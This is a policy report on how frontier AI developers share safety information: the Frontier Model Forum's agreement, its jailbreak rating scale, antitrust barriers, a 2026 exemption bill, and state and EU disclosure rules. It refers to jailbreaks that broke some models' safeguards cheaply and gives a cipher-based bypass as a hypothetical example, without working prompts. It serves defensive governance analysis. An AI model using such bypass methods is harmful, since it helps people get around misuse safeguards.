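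Developers gave up less control when METR studied four of them at once. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could have dropped out silently before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR considered this better than its earlier arrangements, under which some companies had to approve its reports, but said it had not designed the project to hold anyone robustly to account.

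### The debate over unpublished safety research

Outsiders cannot know how much safety research developers keep to themselves. The main objection to keeping this research private is that an attacker can choose which model to use. If only Anthropic knew how to build a good filter, someone who wanted help with a weapon would use another chatbot. According to Anthropic's own analysis, publicly known jailbreaks defeat most models that lack classifiers like its own, which supports this objection.

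Delay in publishing also wastes effort. A developer that started from the 2025 classifier design might decide that a 23.7% increase in computation was too much and leave its customers unscreened. The design in the 2026 paper largely removes that objection. Developers seem to learn from each other's publications. Cunningham and colleagues compare their two-stage design with one that OpenAI had already described, in which a quick filter looks for dangerous topics before a slower one examines the conversation. Their probes also draw on earlier published research.

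Publishing even small lessons can help other developers. During the 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had worked properly, and a fault in the surrounding software had let through part of the answers the classifier flagged. Engineers who read about this will know to test the whole system, and their companies can avoid making the same mistake.

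Attackers usually find ways around defences that once worked, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge, but nobody seems to have measured how much publishing those defences speeds this up.

Supporters of private channels argue that developers could share much more with each other than they would publish. A company's lawyers and press officers might approve sending a frank account of a failed safeguard to twenty engineers at other companies, but not to journalists. Engineers could also exchange the details that make a method work, such as which training examples helped most. Companies could share this information immediately, without first writing a paper or fixing every flaw.

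However, a private channel helps only the people in it. Academics and small developers would get nothing, and some of the most useful criticism comes from people with no stake in the result. Private sharing could also become an excuse to publish less. An industry body can announce that its members exchange safety research, but outsiders can't tell how often they do.

Developers could reduce this problem by sharing privately only what they would not have published anyway, and continuing to publish the rest. Anthropic already does something similar internally with its safety roadmap. It removes passages from the public version to protect its intellectual property and avoid helping attackers, but gives the full text to its board and every full-time employee. Since so many people already have access to it, Anthropic could probably also share it safely with a few safety engineers at other companies,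 at least after removing the commercial secrets.

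## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Six developers already have a private channel for exchanging safety information, which the Frontier Model Forum runs under an agreement its members signed in March 2025. The Forum has published a fair amount about what members may share, but very little about what they have actually shared.

### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), a June statement to Congress by the Forum's executive director, lists the same six companies. The Forum does not appear to have announced any membership changes since.

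The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Its members fund it through fees, and each has a representative on the board. Four of the six board members had jobs in policy or public affairs. INPO, by contrast, reported its ratings to chief executives.

The Frontier Model Forum says in *Our mission* that it does not lobby. It therefore avoids the conflict of interest that the oil spill commission saw in the American Petroleum Institute. But its three mandates are to identify best practices, advance safety research and help people share information, and none of them includes inspecting members.

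### What members may share and how they may use it

The agreement is voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers. It also tested simpler exchanges, such as helping to alert researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks.

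Members can share three categories of information: vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and ways to poison a model's training data. Threats are attempts to break into or manipulate a model, and members can share information about likely attackers and the technical traces they leave. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

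The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief from May 2026, adds that recipients may use what they learn only in nine ways:

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
| --- | --- |
| Threat detection and security | Recognise attackers and the signs of an attack |
| Safe development of models | Change training to close known safety gaps |
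| Incident response | Prepare procedures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Write safety tests and run simulated attacks |
| Safeguards | Improve defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research and enable independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Inform internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Improve systems that spot misuse or intrusion |
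| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

These limits probably matter most for dangerous capabilities. Suppose one member reports that a certain kind of training made its model much better at finding flaws in software. Another member could use the report to write a test for that ability, but copying the training to sell a better coding assistant would fall outside the nine uses. It would be hard to prove that an engineer had done this, since engineers who read the report can't choose to forget the idea.

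The nine listed uses also do not clearly allow a member to tell an inspector how well another member's safeguards work. A regulator trying to identify good practice would want this information, but would probably have to ask each company about its own methods instead.

The Forum says that it has built legal and technical arrangements to keep exchanges secure, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not explained them in any detail. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that "very few public details" exist about how members share information. Outsiders do not know whether the Forum's staff hold the material or only put engineers in touch, who inside each company can see it, or what happens to a member that misuses it. Airlines and pilots can read comparable rules for the aviation safety systems that NASA and MITRE run,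 and those rules contain nothing that would help someone crash an aircraft.

### How far the agreement spreads defences

The three categories describe dangers, and safeguards appear only in the list of uses, as something a member may improve with the information it receives. Suppose a developer discovers that users can get past its classifier by writing requests in an invented cipher. It can send the cipher to the other members, who will test their own models and fix any that fail. They can do this without learning how the first developer solved the problem. A member that has built an unusually good classifier but found no new attack has nothing to share that clearly fits any of the categories.

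Developers have sometimes described a more ambitious exchange. Anthropic wanted developers to tell each other about significant risks "and corresponding mitigations", according to *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities*, its undated page about an earlier trial with other companies. Amazon still seems to expect something similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Amazon's plan to use bodies such as the Forum to share signs of threats, along with "responses and mitigations where appropriate".

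The agreement may well allow members to share defences. The Forum's brief requires only that shared information "relate to" one of the three categories, and a fix for a jailbreak surely relates to the jailbreak. Even on that reading, the agreement does not particularly encourage members to share defences.

The best evidence that they have done so is a progress update from February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It reports that members had shared material including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols". The last phrase suggests defences, but it could cover anything from the design of a classifier to a list of emergency contacts.

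Attack data can also be useful to a defender, because a collection of jailbreaks can be used to train a classifier. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. A developer with a good classifier and the staff to retrain it may need little beyond this data, while a developer without a classifier would mainly learn how many ways its model can be attacked.

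Tests by FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave leads, suggest that the agreement has not made members' safeguards equally strong. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for under $300.

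SpaceXAI is not a member, but Google had signed the agreement 16 months earlier. This is weak evidence against the agreement, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was several months older than Fable 5, and Google may have known how to protect it better but disliked the cost or the extra refusals. Holding up in one test also doesn't make a model permanently safe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that did get GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Still, a customer or regulator could not infer from a company's membership that its filter was effective.

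### The unpublished guidance on dual-use prompts

The February update also mentions a project that comes closer to a shared standard. The Forum had used the agreement to develop "emerging practice documents" and test data for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a good or bad purpose. For example, a question about how to grow a virus more efficiently might come from a vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack.

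Advice on answering such questions would cover how to decide where harmless requests end, which is one of the hardest parts of specifying a misuse safeguard. If the six members adopted the same advice, it could become an industry benchmark. The Forum said in February that it aimed to share more about the documents later in the year. They were not in its list of publications at the end of July, and the Forum does not appear to have released them since.

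Publishing some of this material, especially the test data, would be an information hazard. But biologists whose work depends on these answers and developers outside the Forum have an interest in where the line falls. The Forum could publish the principles and a few mild examples without the full test set.

In a March 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into those developers should make public, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep to themselves. The brief covers tests of what models can do, but the same three groups would suit information about safeguards.

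### What outsiders can check

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum called the first year's results "promising" and said that shared information had led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member companies. This is plausible, since six companies with similar products and many of the same attackers should be able to learn from each other in a year.

Nobody outside the Forum can confirm it, though, because the Forum does not appear to have published the text of the agreement, the number of exchanges or any measurement of their effects. Even one example of a company fixing a flaw because another had warned it about the problem would help, but neither the February update nor the May brief gives one. As of June 2026, the Forum's web page on the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, listed only those two documents and the original announcement.

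Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. This seems a modest request. The Forum could report that members had shared 40 jailbreaks in a year, that 25 of them worked on more than one company's model, and that the median fix took nine days (these figures are invented). An attacker would gain almost nothing from these numbers. SafeOCS already publishes similar counts for offshore drilling without naming companies.

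Counts would need some explanation, because a low count could mean either that members had found few new attacks or that they were not sharing the ones they had found. As in offshore drilling, the company that reports the most may simply be the most diligent. But even if the Forum published only the number of members that had contributed at least once, outsiders could tell whether several companies were sharing information or only one was.

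### A common scale for jailbreaks

The Forum's most useful public contribution so far may be its framework for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. It released the first version in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likens the framework to CVSS, the system that security teams use to score the severity of software flaws.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score each jailbreak on how much extra capability it gives an attacker, how wide a range of tasks it unlocks, how easily someone can use it, and how easily someone could discover it. A jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chatbot to get working attack code would rate far above one that takes an expert a week and yields a vague answer.

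Developers previously graded jailbreaks by their own rules. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It hoped developers and governments could use such a scale to discuss jailbreaks in consistent terms. OpenAI also publicly supports the Forum's version. The announcement includes statements from every member except Meta, though nothing in it suggests that Meta has left or objected.

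The new scale measures attacks, so it does not directly rate a developer's defences. It could do so indirectly if developers published the rating of each jailbreak that outsiders found and how long the fix took, but the announcement contains no commitment to publish ratings. The scale also covers only cyberattacks. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026.

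### Why the Forum separates sharing from reporting

Much of the May brief distinguishes three activities. Suppose a developer finds a customer using a new jailbreak to write ransomware. Closing the account and repairing the filter are incident response. Making a legally required report to a government agency is incident reporting. Sending the jailbreak to other developers so they can prepare is information sharing, which the Forum describes as continuous, voluntary and dependent on trust.

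The Forum warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. If a company knew that each jailbreak it sent to the Forum might start a legal process, its lawyers would tell it to send fewer. The Forum also thinks that near misses and other early warnings should usually be shared through voluntary channels, because broad reporting rules would overwhelm regulators with minor cases.

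The immunity for pilots who report to NASA, which does not cover accidents or crimes, supports part of this argument. Under a similar rule for AI, sharing an event with other developers would never create or remove a duty to report it. The Forum accepts that governments need reports of serious incidents. It wants the definitions to be precise, and it wants the companies that would have to report to help write them.

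A company might call an incident a near miss and share it with competitors without telling the government. INPO makes sure that the regulator hears about unreported breaches, but the Forum has not announced a similar practice. In slides for a May 2026 workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, the Forum said that it was not involved in mandatory incident reporting.

Governments can also make near-miss reports both compulsory and confidential, as SafeOCS's equipment reports are. The Forum's brief treats reporting to government mainly as a matter of oversight and contains little about this combination.

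### Developers outside the Forum

At first only members could take part. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. It also wanted to explore sharing with governments and to distribute tools that were too sensitive to publish. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have named an outside participant or announced that a trial had begun. Three of its members have been planning a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

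A developer can also get access to the shared information by joining the Forum, but it must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. For this purpose, a frontier model is one that outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least a year. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a developer must also publish guidelines for managing risk, have a safety review that can delay or stop a release, support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years.

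These conditions are reasonable for a group that wants serious members, and they could encourage a careless developer to improve so that it can join. But they suit a warning system less well, because a developer with no proper safety review is most likely to be caught unprepared by a new jailbreak. SpaceXAI builds models as capable as some members' models, and its Grok 4.5 was one of the two models that FAR.AI broke cheaply in its tests. It is not publicly known whether SpaceXAI has ever applied to join.

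The Forum's general guidance is public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by the end of July 2026, including a survey of safeguards in general and another of safeguards against biological misuse. An engineer at a small company could learn from them which kinds of defence exist and what each is for, but not how to build one that catches enough attacks without annoying customers. Anthropic's papers on its classifiers are more useful for that than anything the Forum appears to have published.

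### Narrow or wide access

The Forum defends its narrow scope mainly on practical grounds. If the subject is well defined, each company can send the engineers who work on it, and they will receive information they can use. A broader exchange would bring in material that nobody has time to read, and people would stop contributing. In his testimony, Meserole also argued that governments should strengthen existing channels, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions.

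Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them share, especially about adversarial distillation, the unauthorised training of one model on another's outputs. They also need to know when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. Until they have that guidance, a short list of permitted subjects is easier for their lawyers to approve.

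Secrecy is another reason to keep the group small. A working jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous until every affected developer has fixed it, and each additional company that receives it might leak it.

The critics Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that OpenAI's bounty programme for jailbreaks related to biological and similar weapons requires secrecy, as Anthropic's does. If a jailbreak submitted to either programme also works on another company's model, the researcher may not be free to warn that company. Only the developer that received the report is then clearly free to pass it on. The Forum's agreement gives that developer a way to share the report with only five other companies, and sharing is voluntary.

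Google and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. They presumably hear about fewer jailbreaks from outside researchers, so they may depend more than Anthropic and OpenAI do on what other members choose to share.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give the job to an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year, grade them on a common scale and tell every affected developer and the relevant government agencies at the same time. Researchers could publish once developers had had a limited time to make repairs, and the clearinghouse would publish statistics on how often each model failed and how long fixes took. Software companies have worked with a similar body, CERT/CC, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, but the tool still depends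 on developers choosing to respond.

A clearinghouse would be better than the Forum at reaching outsiders and informing the public. It would also hold records of many unfixed weaknesses, which would make it an attractive target. A software company can often fix a flaw completely with one update, whereas a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave a slightly different version working. Publishing a weakness after, say, 90 days could therefore be riskier for AI than for ordinary software.

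Much of this disagreement is about attacks, and both sides have a point there. The case for keeping defences within the group is weaker, because telling a seventh developer how to train a classifier does not show it how to attack the other six, provided that the thresholds and test prompts stay private. The Forum could keep new jailbreaks among its members while they repair their models, and offer the resulting defences to any developer that will use them.

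FAR.AI tried something similar in public when it released, alongside its leaderboard, a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" built entirely from defences that developers already use in their products. The Forum's members know far more about how well those defences work and what they cost. With their permission, the Forum could produce a more detailed version and give it to developers that have not joined.

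## Antitrust limits on cooperation between AI developers

The Forum's members compete with each other, so they risk breaking US antitrust law when they exchange information or agree on precautions. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It has no exception for safety, and an informal understanding can count as an agreement. Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, which would be a very large sum for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

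### What courts forbid and what they weigh

Courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal in themselves, or "per se". Competitors who fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less cannot defend themselves by showing that the result was reasonable. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition in the particular case against any benefit to competition, such as a better product.

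The rule of reason normally applies to exchanges of technical information. If Anthropic tells OpenAI about a jailbreak, both companies' customers get safer chatbots and prices don't change. But engineers who compare classifiers may also reveal what their safeguards cost or when their next model is due, and companies that know this about each other can more easily avoid competing.

Agreements on precautions are riskier. If four developers agree not to release any model until they have tested it for three months, a court could see that as an agreement to withhold products from their customers, even if the developers think of it as a safety rule.

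Good intentions might not help AI developers much under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it assumed that competition itself was harmful.

Courts and regulators have reason to be wary of safety agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the main American carmakers of using a patent-sharing agreement on pollution-control equipment to delay installing it. The companies settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers could be similarly tempted to put off costly misuse filters. Developers that share a filter could also quietly agree that none of them will install a better one.

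In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had issued in 2000. They have since asked for public comments on a replacement. The withdrawal left lawyers with less to rely on, but the guidelines had never dealt with AI. Their "safety zone" generally covered collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, and the Forum's six members would probably have exceeded that.

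Companies can still ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the answer often takes months, which is too slow for a jailbreak that attackers are already using. Antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives developers more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

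### Why developers discuss detecting distillation but not stopping it

Adversarial distillation shows where developers' lawyers have set the limit on cooperation. A copier opens accounts with a developer, often under false names, and sends prompts chosen to elicit the model's best answers. It then trains its own model to imitate them. The copy lacks the developer's classifiers, as stolen weights would, and does not reliably inherit the original model's trained refusals.

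Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may look normal for a busy programmer. A developer has to connect the accounts to detect the campaign, which is harder if whoever is copying the models also spreads requests across several companies.

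Developers can help each other by comparing account details, network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Two companies that hold the same hash can tell that they have almost certainly received the same prompt, without showing each other what their customers wrote. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single word of the prompt, so it catches only exact copies.

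Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) described them as sharing ways to prevent distillation, which would go further than detecting it.

Meserole, the Forum's director, later gave Congress an account closer to Bloomberg's. Just Security quotes him as saying that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

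This caution makes some legal sense. A company that receives a list of suspicious network addresses can still decide for itself what to do about them, but if three developers agree to refuse the same customers, they may be organising a boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal in itself. An honest business wrongly identified as a copier would then lose access to all three developers' models. Developers could also slow distillation by jointly limiting early access to new models, but a court might regard that as an agreement to restrict output.

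Meserole also testified that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. Nobody seems to know how much of that change came from distillation and how much from the foreign laboratories' own research.

### The precedent in cybersecurity

Companies used to have similar antitrust worries about warning each other of computer attacks. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that antitrust law was not, and should not be, "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing".

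The statement described how two federal agencies intended to enforce the law. It could not stop a customer or a state from suing, and many companies remained uneasy. Congress therefore passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act in December 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with them, for cybersecurity purposes. The Act also covers the exchange of defensive measures, so companies can share ways to counter a threat as well as information about it.

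Just Security suggests that the Act may not have changed much about what was legal, but made the law far clearer. It does not cover most of the dangers AI developers want to discuss, such as a chatbot helping someone make a biological weapon. Its future has also been uncertain. In June 2026, ArcaMax reported that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal.

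### The 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026, two senators and two representatives, with one from each party in each chamber, introduced a bill to give AI developers similar protection. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six covered risks. The table pairs each with an example of a safeguard that developers might want to discuss:

| Covered risk | Possible subject of an exchange |
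| --- | --- |
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | Signs of fraudulent accounts |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon | Misuse classifiers |
| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, or operators lose control of it | Limits on what AI agents can operate |
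| People become much less able to oversee AI or shut it down | Monitoring of AI agents inside a company |
| AI improves AI autonomously and creates a substantial risk of any of the above | Procedures for halting a training run |
| Someone gains unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries | Protection of model weights |

Filters against ordinary fraud or advice on self-harm would generally fall outside the list, however much developers could learn from each other about them.

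The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, provided they do so in good faith and only to deal with that risk. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so one developer could lend another its classifier or an engineer. The recipient would need reasonable internal controls to prevent any other use of the material. The Forum's list of nine permitted uses might be a starting point for those controls.

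Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI solely to reduce a covered risk. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction, but they would not have to wait for approval. The department would have to keep the notice from the public and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction, so customers might never learn why several new models were delayed.

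A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it more likely than not met the conditions. For a purpose to count as exclusive, no more than an "insubstantial part" of the conduct may serve another purpose. This could be difficult to show in a case about distillation, because developers want to stop copiers to protect their sales as well as national security. Even a developer with a good defence might have to pay for a long lawsuit to establish it.

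The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the cooperation if the company failed to prove its case, or if the cooperation was reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall. For example, a joint delay might increase those risks by leaving hospitals without a model that finds flaws in their software while attackers used a foreign one.

Two of the bill's limits could cause trouble for developers trying to build a shared benchmark. The protection for exchanging information does not cover boycotts, so an agreement to block the same suspected copiers might need to qualify as a restriction on use, with advance notice. The protection also excludes exchanges of "price or cost information". A developer that privately told its competitors how much computation its classifier needed might be sharing cost information, although they would need that information to judge whether the safeguard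 was practicable.

The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), names the Forum among the bodies through which companies could cooperate. Google is the only frontier developer on the release's list of supporters.

PolicySoup's *Establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) lists the Senate version as referred to the Judiciary Committee and the House version as at the same stage. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had also secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one point in 2026. By early December, neither version of the separate bill appeared to have left committee. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

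### Whether the law is the main obstacle

Most of the detailed case for the bill comes from people who helped to shape it. The analysis in Just Security is by members of the Law Reform Institute, who disclose that the institute drafted a proposal on the subject in 2025, advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. Their evidence includes off-the-record remarks by developers' employees, which readers cannot check, and Meserole's testimony, which is first-hand but comes from the head of a body whose members would benefit from the bill.

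They also accept that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation, although they call antitrust fears "a central factor". Rivalry affects decisions about speed. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that senior employees of several developers signed a statement in July that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, but OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies don't need to wait for an exemption to begin work.

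The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks without an antitrust exemption, and Anthropic and OpenAI have tested each other's models, so the law leaves room for a good deal of sharing. Antitrust fears probably do contribute to the members' silence on how to counter distillation. Rivalry is a poor explanation for that silence, since they all lose when an outsider copies their models. Antitrust fears are a less convincing reason for a developer not to explain its biology filter to a competitor.

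Clear guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC would be an easy way to test whether antitrust risk or commercial rivalry is the larger obstacle to sharing safeguard methods. If the agencies announced that such exchanges were normally lawful, and developers still shared very little, rivalry would look like the larger obstacle. The test would not be conclusive, because private plaintiffs could still sue.

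On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Huamani reports that the complaint relies largely on Amodei's public essay calling for cooperation and the other companies' public replies. The plaintiffs argue that a joint slowdown would give customers less for their money, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

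Opponents of an antitrust exemption worry that companies would use it to collude. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption while lobbying for new regulations (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse".

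In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of unnamed antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries adopting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber had asked the experts about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities, so their answers do not show that they would object to a law covering only the exchange of safeguard methods.

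Much of this opposition concerns slowdowns, which the bill covers under the same exemption as ordinary warnings. Congress could separate the two and protect technical exchanges first. Developers can also avoid most of the antitrust problem by publishing their methods, since a company that publishes on its own initiative has made no agreement with its competitors.

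## Disclosure laws that allow redaction

Three US state laws require large developers to publish a description of how they manage catastrophic risks, but let them redact sensitive passages. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Developers that follow the European Union's Code of Practice instead give the regulator a full account and publish only a summary.

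### California and New York

The state laws share a definition of a large frontier developer: one that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish a framework that covers ten subjects, including how it applies safeguards, protects unreleased model weights and adopts "industry-consensus best practices". With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk.

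California's SB 53 lets a developer redact information when "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law (AGORA's unofficial copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns allow. The developer must keep the redacted information for five years.

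The law allows developers to redact trade secrets, a category broad enough to cover most of what another developer would need to build the same safeguard. It does not list embarrassment or fear of lawsuits as grounds for redaction. Developers also judge for themselves which redactions are necessary, since the law does not require them to show anyone the full version. California's attorney general could presumably demand that version in an investigation, and it should still exist because of the five-year retention rule. A dishonest justification for a redaction might also break the law's ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

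Martinez points out in a law review post that the permission to redact covers only published documents. Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any risk assessments of models they use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The final law keeps the summaries confidential and exempts them from public records requests.

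New York's redaction rule, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, is almost word for word the same as California's, including the five-year period. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical frameworks. One small difference is that California's law asks how a developer "approaches" each subject, while New York's requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. A developer that redacted most of its section on safeguards might therefore have more trouble in New York.

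An earlier version of the New York bill, from the New York State Senate, would have let the attorney general see the unredacted safety protocol on request. It would also have required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Neither provision is in the final law. However, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office that will run the scheme consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, though it does not specify whether the office could insist on unredacted copies.

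### The Illinois auditor

Illinois copied the grounds for redaction, the duty to explain each redaction and the five-year rule, and added an audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, when the duty to publish a framework also begins. The auditor must have access to the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act.

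The developer can set strict conditions on this access, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbidding notes or copies. American nuclear inspectors could similarly read INPO's reports only at the plant. The developer is not allowed to have a financial interest in the auditor or make payment depend on the result.

The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the Act that contains the redaction rule, so an auditor should check whether each redaction was necessary. Nobody has to do this in California or New York. The auditor does not have to judge the quality of the safeguards, so a developer can pass by carrying out modest plans, as with certification in the chemical industry.

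Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving the report. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and their right to see the report on request is subject to the same redactions. Yet the Act exempts any unredacted audit report that the state holds from freedom of information requests. Its drafters may have expected officials to obtain one another way, such as during an investigation.

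### What the EU's AI Office receives

The European Commission's AI Office oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers can use the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. The Commission's power to enforce the rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

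The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires two main documents. A Framework sets out the developer's general approach, and the developer must give the AI Office unredacted access to it within five business days of final approval. A Model Report covers a particular model and is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. The developer may redact the Model Report only if national security law requires it.

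The Model Report must describe every safety measure, explain how it meets the Code's requirement to withstand attacks such as jailbreaks, and give its limitations. It must also include the results of relevant tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. The AI Office can also ask for a "detailed description" of the safeguards, which the developer must keep for at least ten years after the model's release.

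The public gets much less. A developer publishes summaries of the two documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not require it to mark or explain the removals, so readers of a European summary, unlike readers of a Californian framework, may not know that anything has been removed.

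The main differences are as follows:

| Rules | Grounds for withholding from the public | Must the developer explain the gaps? | Who must be able to see the full version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Yes, as far as those concerns allow | Nobody |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | The same | Nobody, unless the new office requires it |
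| Illinois SB 315 | The same | The same | An independent auditor, from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Effectiveness of safeguards, sensitive commercial information | No | The AI Office |

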